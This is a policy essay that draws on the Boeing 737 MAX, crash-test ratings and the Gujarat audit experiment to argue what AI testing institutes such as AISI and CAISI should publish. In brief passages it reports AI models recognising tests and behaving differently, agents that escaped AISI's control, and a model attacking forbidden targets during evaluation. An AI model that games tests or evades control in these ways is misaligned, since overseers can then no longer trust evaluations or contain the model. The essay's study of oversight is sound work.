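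### The Boeing 737 MAX

Some critics of voluntary AI testing want a regulator that can refuse approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has that power over American aircraft, and on 8 March 2017 it approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. MCAS relied on only one sensor at a time, and most pilots did not know it existed until after the first crash.

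Congress mandated a programme that lets plane manufacturers do some of the FAA's certification work, as Good Morning America explained. At Boeing, employees called authorized representatives acted on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) documents four instances in which these employees failed to represent the FAA's interests. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, at the height of the certification work, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure".

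In the most damaging example, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator test, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing had no legal duty to disclose it.

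Boeing also influenced how closely the FAA examined MCAS. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". One authorized representative agreed. In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

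The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft FAA survey, 43% of the staff who responded thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, which Fortune (2020) called more searing than some earlier investigations, but its evidence included about 600,000 pages of documents. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

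A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's system of delegating checks to manufacturers was effective and should be kept. Flying had become extremely safe while manufacturers did much of the checking, and no regulator could easily hire enough engineers to replace them. The FAA's mistake was perhaps to rely on Boeing both to do the checks and to report whether they were done well.

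Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said of the 737 MAX that "it was compliant and not safe". Foreign regulators seem to have drawn a similar conclusion, since China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the plane before the FAA did. Europe's regulator had largely relied on the FAA's judgement of American planes, but it carried out its own review before it let the MAX fly again.

### Crash tests that buyers can compare

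The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began crash-testing new cars for the public in 1979. It uses these tests to tell buyers how well some cars perform beyond the legal minimum, not to approve cars. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet that minimum.

The agency buys cars from dealers, as a customer would. In the original test, a laboratory drove each car into a rigid wall at 35 miles an hour, five more than the legal standard required at the time. Instruments in crash-test dummies measured the forces on the head and chest, and engineers converted the measurements into a probability of serious injury. Since 1993 the agency has published the results as stars. On the original scale, a car earned five stars if the probability was 10% or less and one star if it was 46% or more. Dealers have had to display the ratings on the window sticker since 2007.

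A star rating is coarse, but it has several levels, and bad results appear in the same place as good ones. However, hitting a wall in the test is similar to hitting a car of the same weight, so a small car with five stars may protect its driver less well against a large pickup than the rating suggests.

The ratings predict what happens on the road. In a 1994 study of real head-on collisions between cars of similar weight, Charles Kahane, a statistician at the agency, found that drivers whose cars had done well in the tests were 20 to 25% less likely to die than drivers whose cars had done badly. Comparing drivers in the same collision reduces the bias that could arise if careful people buy safer cars. Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall studied European ratings in 2002 and found that cars with three or four stars had about 30% less risk of severe or fatal injury than cars with two stars or no rating.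 They found no difference for minor injuries.

The evidence that ratings changed car design is more anecdotal. Euro NCAP, a European testing programme that several governments support, published its first results in 1997 and gave the Rover 100 one star for protecting adult occupants. Sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making the car within a year. Manufacturers complained that the tests were so severe that no car could earn four stars. A Volvo earned four that July, and a Renault earned the first five in 2001. The Rover 100 was an old design near the end of its life, and cars were getting safer anyway, but the ratings very likely made some difference.

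Carmakers also design for the test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began crashing cars so that only the front corner on the driver's side hit a barrier. Many cars did badly, and manufacturers strengthened them. In 2016 the institute crashed the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. Some manufacturers had reinforced mainly the side that the institute tested. Drivers were safer, but passengers who trusted the rating were less protected than they thought. The institute soon began rating both sides.

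Buying the cars from dealers prevents a cruder kind of cheating, in which a carmaker modifies the cars it submits for testing. In 2023 the Japanese carmaker Daihatsu admitted that it had altered the door linings of cars used in side-impact tests for official approval, but not those of the roughly 88,000 cars it sold.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Regulators, auditors and factories agreed that the results were unreliable, and an audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have.

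For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system at 473 factories over two years. They made four changes at about half of the factories, chosen at random.

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees. Other factories paid about 24,000 on average.
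- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to those repeat checks earned more.

Under the old system, the auditors invented results. They reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a factory would seem compliant without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance.

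The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. Their honesty therefore depended heavily on who hired and paid them and on whether anyone might check their reports.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three as a package. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. Some false reporting continued, and auditors and checkers might learn to collude if the system ran longer than two years.

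The factories' average emissions then fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly because the dirtiest factories cleaned up. This estimate depends on a few control factories with very high readings, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it by a third to a half. The proportion of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This pattern makes sense because more honest audits gave the worst polluters reason to fear punishment. The regulator rarely ordered a closure or cut off the power when a factory was slightly over the limit, but it took one of these steps in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

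Nobody measured whether people living near the factories trusted the new audits more, though they would have had better reason to if they had known about them.

### Who chose, who paid and who checked

The table compares these arrangements, with separate rows for the old and new systems in Gujarat.

| Case | Who chose the tester | Who paid | Who could publish | Who checked the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
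| BSE before 1996 | Government | Taxpayers | Mainly ministers and officials | Nobody routinely, then a public inquiry |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, under FAA supervision | Boeing, for the delegated work | Boeing and the FAA | The FAA, which relied on Boeing for information |
| American crash tests | The safety agency | Taxpayers | The agency | Insurers' tests and accident statistics |
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Reports went to the regulator | Almost nobody |
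| Gujarat, new system | A random draw | A central fund | Reports went to the regulator | Independent engineering colleges |

Public funding did not guarantee candour. Taxpayers paid the officials who reassured the public about beef, and those officials had no personal stake in beef companies' profits, but they worked for ministers who wanted to keep the public calm. AISI and CAISI are also publicly funded and answer to politicians.

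Being able to check the tester seems to matter more. In the crash tests and the Gujarat experiment, someone outside the testing body could find out fairly quickly and cheaply that a result was wrong. With BSE and the 737 MAX, most outsiders learned that the official position was mistaken only after people had died.

In Gujarat, the reports went to a regulator that could close a factory, so publication was not essential. American crash-test ratings carry no penalty, but millions of buyers can see them and choose another car. In both cases, the results reached people who could hurt the company's business. A confidential AI test reaches the developer and a few officials, who have no licensing power.

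### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A car design usually stays on sale for several years, so its crash test results remain useful to buyers long after publication. The insurers' institute took four years to discover that some carmakers had strengthened only one side of their cars. An AI developer might replace its leading model several times in four years, and it can change a model's safeguards after release without telling anyone who read the test results.

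Crash testers also know much better what their measurements mean. Decades of research connect the force on a dummy's chest to broken ribs, and accident records show whether cars with good ratings save lives. No comparable records connect a model's score on a simulated cyberattack to the harm it will do, and for the worst risks, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus, collecting them would require a disaster to happen first. AI is in this way more like BSE, which takes years to cause symptoms in people. Officials had to make statements about the risk of BSE before they had the evidence, and they would probably have kept more trust if they had said how unsure they were.

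Unlike a car body, software may behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI models that recognise tests are a harder problem, because they can do so without any engineer having intended it.

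Some AI results are also dangerous to publish because they could help someone build a weapon, which a crash rating can't do. But that danger would not have excused the secrecy in the earlier scandals. Without helping any criminal, the government could have said that it had become less certain about beef, and Boeing could have told the FAA that its pilot took more than ten seconds.

In one way, an AI model is easier to recheck than a factory. In Gujarat, the typical repeat check took place ten days after the audit, by which time a factory's emissions might have changed. A second team can test an exact copy of an AI model months later, if the developer has kept the version the first team tested and is willing to share it.

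## What an institute would have to disclose

A testing institute could keep every dangerous detail to itself and still tell the public much more than AISI or CAISI does now. Outsiders could judge most tests if the institute published:

- a register of the models it tested, the models developers refused to supply and the models they never offered
- the terms of its agreements with developers
- the version it tested, the time it had and the access it got
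- its results, with their uncertainty and a list of what it did not test
- what the developer changed in response
- all of this by a fixed date tied to the model's release
- who ordered each redaction, and on what grounds
- its own errors

None of these items requires the institute to reveal a test question or a working attack.

### Which models, and on what terms

A register would have settled the question that Narayan's speech left open about Claude Opus 5.5. It would pose almost no safety risk. An entry published before release could reveal an unannounced product, but the institute could wait until the model went on sale to publish it.

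The more serious drawback concerns access. A developer will dislike being listed as having refused, especially if the refusal was not its own idea, as may have been the case when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The register should therefore include the company's explanation.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on new medicines, already does something similar. When a company sends no evidence on a drug, the institute publishes a notice that names the company and the drug and explains that it cannot make a recommendation. The company risks losing NHS sales, whereas an AI developer can sell a model that AISI has never seen.

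Publishing the terms of an institute's agreements with developers would show whether a developer can veto a report. This would pose little safety risk, though developers might compare terms and each demand the most generous. Standard terms would prevent that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, recommends standard terms to make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.

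Some private testers already publish their terms. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including Apollo Research, which is sending six people to work inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts weaken its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

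The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's arrangement with outside evaluators but argued that it fell short of a pledge by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give them the same access as employees. He could make that comparison because the terms of the arrangement were public, which AISI's terms are not.

AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, evaluators should disclose who they are, what they examined, the limits on their access, any restrictions on publication and any financial dependence on the developer. Their pay should not depend on the result, and they should be free to choose their own methods. AISI already meets the condition on pay, because taxpayers fund its testing. It could adopt the disclosure rules without new legislation,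 if its agreements with developers allow.

### What the testers had, and what they found

Readers can judge whether a test was strict or lenient if they know which version of the model was tested, how long the testers had and what access they were given. Brundage and colleagues accept that some details of an audit's scope should stay private, but think readers need to know who carried it out, when, why and how. Once a model is on sale, its developer has little reason to object if an institute reveals, for example, that testers had nine days and a copy without safeguards. Companies can evidently publish how long testing lasted, since OpenAI did so for Apollo's tests in its system card for GPT-6 Astra.

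Identifying the version is hard because a developer can leave the model unchanged but relax a filter, connect a new tool or rewrite the standing instructions, and the product may then behave differently. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They want every audit to state the conditions its conclusions depend on, and to lapse when those conditions change. An AISI report could specify which changes would make its results out of date.

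An institute would have to publish the number of attempts as well as the success rate. Astra attacked forbidden targets in 60 of 499 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 15% if the runs are independent. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval about nine times as wide. Publishing these counts creates no safety risk, and AISI already does it in its better reports.

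Disclosure is harder in biology because the details of a test can be hazardous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its three lead authors started from a checklist by co-author Luca Righetti and added common shortcomings they had seen in developers' reports. Outside reviewers with experience in transparency standards, test design or chemical and biological misuse then commented on the standard. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies and nothing for the rest.

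A follow-up paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), compared the standard with three developers' reports from spring 2025, partly to find out which recommendations were hard to follow. The reports predate the standard, so their gaps don't show that developers broke a commitment to follow it. Because the scoring gives every criterion the same weight, a report could score well overall while leaving out the one fact that would change a reader's mind. Still, AISI could apply the standard to its own biology reports so that readers could see what was missing.

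A low score may also mean that the test was broken. The UK government's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* therefore requires anyone submitting a test to supply a log of a human or a leading model completing at least one sample, and to check by hand for technical faults that could make a model underperform. Without these checks, an impossible task would make every model look safe. An institute could say in one sentence that its test had passed both checks, without publishing the log.

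The list of dangers the institute did not test is the disclosure most likely to prevent false comfort. It could be a simple table marking each danger as "tested", "not tested" or "tested, result withheld". A very detailed list might show criminals where to look, so the categories should be broad. AISI's reports usually explain the limits of the tests they describe, but not which other dangers the institute did not test.

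### What happened after the test

To show whether its private warnings lead to repairs, an institute could publish yearly counts of the serious flaws it reported and how many of them the developer fixed before release, fixed afterwards or has not fixed. Developers might then fix the easy flaws to improve their numbers, so the institute should separate the counts by severity. OpenAI and Anthropic have described some repairs, but they chose which ones to disclose.

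Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, has shown how to disclose a flaw without explaining it. Since 2025, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it has announced the affected company and product and the deadline for a fix. It publishes the technical details later. This pressures the company while giving attackers very little information.

A fixed publication date would stop officials from choosing a convenient time to publish, and the public could learn something from a missed deadline. Thirty days after release seems reasonable, with an extension if publication would expose a flaw that the developer has not yet fixed. Deadlines can lead to rushed reports, and they achieve little if nobody enforces them. American law requires the results of many clinical trials to be reported within a year of completion, but Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre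 found in 2020 that only 41% of the trials they examined had met the deadline.

Readers also need to know who ordered each redaction, to help them judge whether it protects the public from a virus recipe or just protects a minister. The institute could mark each gap in its report with the body that requested it and a broad reason, such as "developer, trade secret". This would take almost no effort, although in rare cases naming a security agency might itself reveal sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a summary of an audit with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair, and that disputes over redactions should go to arbitration.

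AISI has already disclosed some of its own errors, including the agents that escaped its control and the misconfigured router in its Zero Energy test. Such admissions can embarrass ministers and make developers nervous about sharing models. Regular reporting would make each admission less newsworthy. The reports should include a count of serious flaws that AISI's tests missed and other people later found. No institute has published how often its tests fail, so this count would give outsiders their first rough idea.

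### How much a test can assure

Even complete disclosure cannot make a short test more thorough. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs are their own rough estimates, and the dates are predictions from January 2026. The dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment.

| Level | Typical length | What readers must still take on trust | Cost | Feasible |
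|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | That the areas examined are typical and the company is not deceiving the auditor | $1m or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
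| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system, mostly through the same kind of access customers have, and reads a few internal documents. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff and checks that the tested model is the one on sale. AAL-4 is meant to give enough certainty for a treaty between rival governments, and would involve unannounced inspections and taking apart hardware samples to look for tampering.

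The proposal recommends AAL-1 for all leading systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A typical AISI test is probably closest to AAL-1. AISI may sometimes get deeper access, but it seldom describes its access, so outsiders can't be sure. AISI could afford AAL-2 audits. Ten a year, at $1m each, would cost about a ninth of its budget, but nearly all of CAISI's.

Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private organisations, supervised by a public body. They doubt that governments can recruit enough experts or keep up with the industry, and they don't want one institution to hold too much power. The concern about power seems stronger than the doubts about government capacity, given how many experts AISI has attracted. Several contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in what the paper recommends.

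Private auditors again raise the problem of who pays. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and fund them, much as a central fund paid the auditors in the Gujarat experiment. The paper overlooks AISI and CAISI when it says that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by the companies or by testers the companies selected. Developers do, however, decide whether to give the two institutes access.

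### Checking what has to stay secret

Some results will stay secret even if an institute wants to be open. The public has more reason to believe those results if someone outside the institute has checked them.

In Britain that could be the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose nine members come from both Houses of Parliament, oversee MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and can read secret material. The prime minister can remove passages from the committee's reports that would harm the agencies' work, but each report must state whether he has done so. He and the committee could agree to add AISI's secret work to the committee's remit without a new Act of Parliament.

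The committee would be good at spotting a public summary that misrepresented a secret report, but much worse at spotting a badly designed test, because few of its members are engineers. It can also be slow. It sent its report on Russia to Downing Street in October 2019 but did not publish it until July 2020, after an election and a long wait for new members. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has technical staff with security clearance. It could examine CAISI's secret tests and publish an unclassified version of its findings.

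A second institute could repeat a random 20% of AISI's tests, the share the Gujarat researchers used. AISI tested more than 30 systems in about two years, or roughly 15 a year, so the second institute would repeat about three a year. At the AAL-1 prices above, those three would cost between $0.9m and $1.8m, at most about 2% of AISI's budget.

Institutes need similar methods before they can check one another's work. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is a start. It is the first guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and AISI expects it to make different institutes' evaluations easier to compare. The obstacle is political, because a second institute can repeat a test only if it has access to the model, and that may depend on the US government, as in the access dispute of September 2026. Institutes that cooperate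 closely may also hesitate to embarrass one another.

Some results are dangerous only for a time. An institute could withhold the details of an attack until the developer has fixed the flaw, then publish them. To prove that it had not rewritten the report in the meantime, it could publish, on the day of the model's release, a cryptographic hash, which is a short string of characters calculated from the report. Changing even one word of the report would produce a different string, and nobody could work back from the string to the text, provided the report included some random characters to prevent guessing. Once the full report came out, anyone could recalculate the hash to check that the report was unchanged, but this would not prove that it was honest.

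Technical methods can also keep the test questions hidden from the developer and prevent the tester from copying the model. Each side can encrypt its material and send it to a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The chip confirms which program it is running, tests the model on the questions and releases only the scores that both sides agreed to share.

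OpenMined, a non-profit that began working with CAISI in March 2026, has tried this with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues. If the method works on full-sized models, an outside inspector could confirm that a particular model produced a particular score without seeing either the model or the questions. The inspector would still have to trust the chip and could not tell whether the questions were good. Enclaves are also better suited to question sets than to tests in which experts improvise attacks for weeks.

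### The standards AISI has promised

AISI may soon propose its own rules. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned in November that oversight might fall behind and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026; reported in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

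Burnham then promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20, the group of large economies, in Miami in mid-December. The standards are for discussion, and he has asked companies to work with AISI on them, so they will bind nobody unless governments later write them into law. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* still described them as forthcoming at the start of December, and no draft seems to have appeared since. AISI did publish technical guidance in October on gaps in the evaluation of leading models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*), but that was seven weeks before Burnham's promise.

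Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI that November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles for it:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public hear about the risks, and developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly.
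- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

The second and third principles would help institutes get information from developers. The fourth treats public confidence as a goal in itself, as ministers have done since 2023. But none of the four requires an institute to tell the public anything it has learned, including its test results. The AISI standards could correct this by including duties for testers as well as developers.

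International agreement will be hard to get. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and most of the leading developers are American. But Britain would not need his consent to publish a register of AISI's own tests.

### Would developers walk away?

Compulsory openness might lead some developers to stop supplying models, and the benefits would outweigh this only if few enough left. In the invented example used earlier, private testing lowered the risk of a serious flaw from 20% to 13%, because the test found 70% of flaws and developers fixed half of those. Suppose developers, embarrassed by publication, fix 80% of the flaws found. The risk for a tested model falls to 8.8%, while models that leave the scheme stay at 20%. The average risk is then lower than under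 private testing as long as fewer than 37.5% of models leave. If developers fixed only 60% of the flaws found, the limit would be about 17%. Either limit would be lower still if the most dangerous models were the first to leave.

Nobody knows the real figures, but the objection is weaker for some disclosures than for others. Developers have little to fear if AISI admits its own mistakes or records that a minister removed a paragraph. A register of refusals or a list of unfixed flaws would worry them more, so a cautious institute could introduce those last.

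Developers also seem more willing to accept scrutiny than the objection implies. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publish unfavourable findings although no law required it. *'Beyond our control'*, in The Business Times, reported that on 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked Congress to require outside evaluators inside AI companies and to let the government halt dangerous models. A market leader may gain from rules that burden its rivals, but it would be odd for Anthropic to withdraw from testing because it became compulsory.

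The industry as a whole is more guarded. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an association of leading developers, agrees that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims, but only "where appropriate", which leaves companies considerable discretion. A coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen objected to such discretion in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, arguing that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". In the letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asks for compulsory, independent audits.

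A law that compelled access would remove the threat to withdraw. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, suggests in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain make transparency a condition of operating there. That might work, but Britain is a modest market, and a developer that disliked the terms could release its best models there later or not at all. Developers could also cooperate grudgingly, since it is easier to force a company to hand over a model than to make its engineers helpful.

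Brundage and colleagues suggest a gentler sanction that needs no new law. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about whatever it could not see, as financial auditors sometimes do. An institute could write that it could not examine a model's biological safeguards and so had no basis for confidence in them.

### What the law could require

The EU's AI Act gives officials the strongest powers of access. Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate serious risks, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can restrict a model, order its withdrawal, or fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

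The Act helps the public much less. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests, and the evaluation powers do not oblige them to publish what they find. A European regulator could therefore know far more than AISI but disclose less. Its silence would still be somewhat more reassuring than AISI's, because the regulator could have acted on a bad result.

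California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a report by the time they release a new leading model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say how far outside evaluators took part. If a developer removes something to protect a trade secret or public safety, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

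SB 53 already requires two items on the list, the fixed date and the explanation of redactions, from companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A government would struggle to argue that its own institute could not do the same. The law's weaknesses are that the developer writes the report and that the maximum fine of $1m per violation is small for such companies.

Illinois instead has a law on outside audits. An audit can check claims that California lets a company make without one. Its value depends on the standard the auditor uses, and Brundage and colleagues note that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards and mostly require companies to have some kind of policy. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own policy may approve a company whose policy is weak.

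None of these laws gives AISI or CAISI anything to publish, or protects them if they do publish. Britain could pass a short Act that combines the European power to demand a model, the Californian deadline, and a right to publish like the Food Standards Agency's. The Act could also give a security-cleared committee access to AISI reports that are too dangerous to publish.

### When testers cannot judge the system

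Rost doubts that openness will be enough for the most capable systems. He compares them with COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS predicts no better than untrained volunteers. Its formula is a trade secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if the company revealed how it worked. Disclosure would not solve the problem of a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour, because the testers themselves would not understand what they had seen.

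He is right that publishing a bad test doesn't make it good. If AISI's staff misread a model, a full account of their work would mostly lead readers to the same mistake, although an outside expert might notice it. The November letter suggests AISI has similar worries about future systems.

But most of the list concerns people's behaviour, which is no harder to understand when the model is highly capable. A citizen can understand that a developer allowed only two days for testing, or that a minister cut a page from a report. Rost writes that his theory would be wrong if someone found a highly capable system surrounded by ordinary secrecy, the kind that disclosure can remove. AISI's unpublished agreements look like at least a partial example.

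Openness also becomes more useful as testers become less sure, provided they report their doubts. AISI did this when it said that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. Apollo's work at OpenAI will examine directly whether the company could detect a model's reasoning if the model were trying to undermine its safeguards. If an institute finds that it can no longer judge a model, that is probably the most important result it could publish, and it would give people reason to worry more.

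### The list applied to two tests

The table compares what is public about AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra with the list, whether the information came from AISI or the developers. An item is met only if all of it is public. "Unknown" means the public record is not enough to decide. Results and untested areas have separate rows because AISI handled them differently.

| Disclosure | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | Reason |
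|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Unmet | Unmet | AISI named both models but keeps no public list of refusals or models not offered |
| Terms of the agreement | Unmet | Unmet | Neither agreement is public |
| Version, time and access | Unmet | Unmet | No dates for either test |
| Results and uncertainty | Met | Met | Numbers of attempts and the main caveats are public |
| What AISI did not test | Unmet | Unknown | The Mythos post covers only cyber; it is unclear which other dangers AISI examined in Astra |
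| What the developer changed | Unmet | Unknown | No account from Anthropic; OpenAI mentioned follow-up experiments |
| Publication within 30 days | Met | Met | Six days after the announcement for Mythos; on launch day for Astra, with a comparison 25 days later |
| Who ordered redactions | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody has said whether anyone removed anything |
| AISI's own errors | Unknown | Unknown | AISI reported none, and there may have been none |

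Another reader might mark some of these differently. Mythos Preview went only to selected organisations, so its announcement was not a normal release. A stricter reader would also want AISI to publish the range of uncertainty rather than leave readers to calculate it. Both tests are among AISI's best documented. For many of the 30 or more systems it has tested, most entries would probably be "unmet".

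AISI did well on the items researchers care about most, the results and prompt publication. The gaps are mostly administrative. After a release, AISI could add the test dates, list the dangers it did not examine and state whether anyone had asked for cuts, without needing new information from the developer. Its agreements may forbid some of this, which is a good reason to publish the agreements first.
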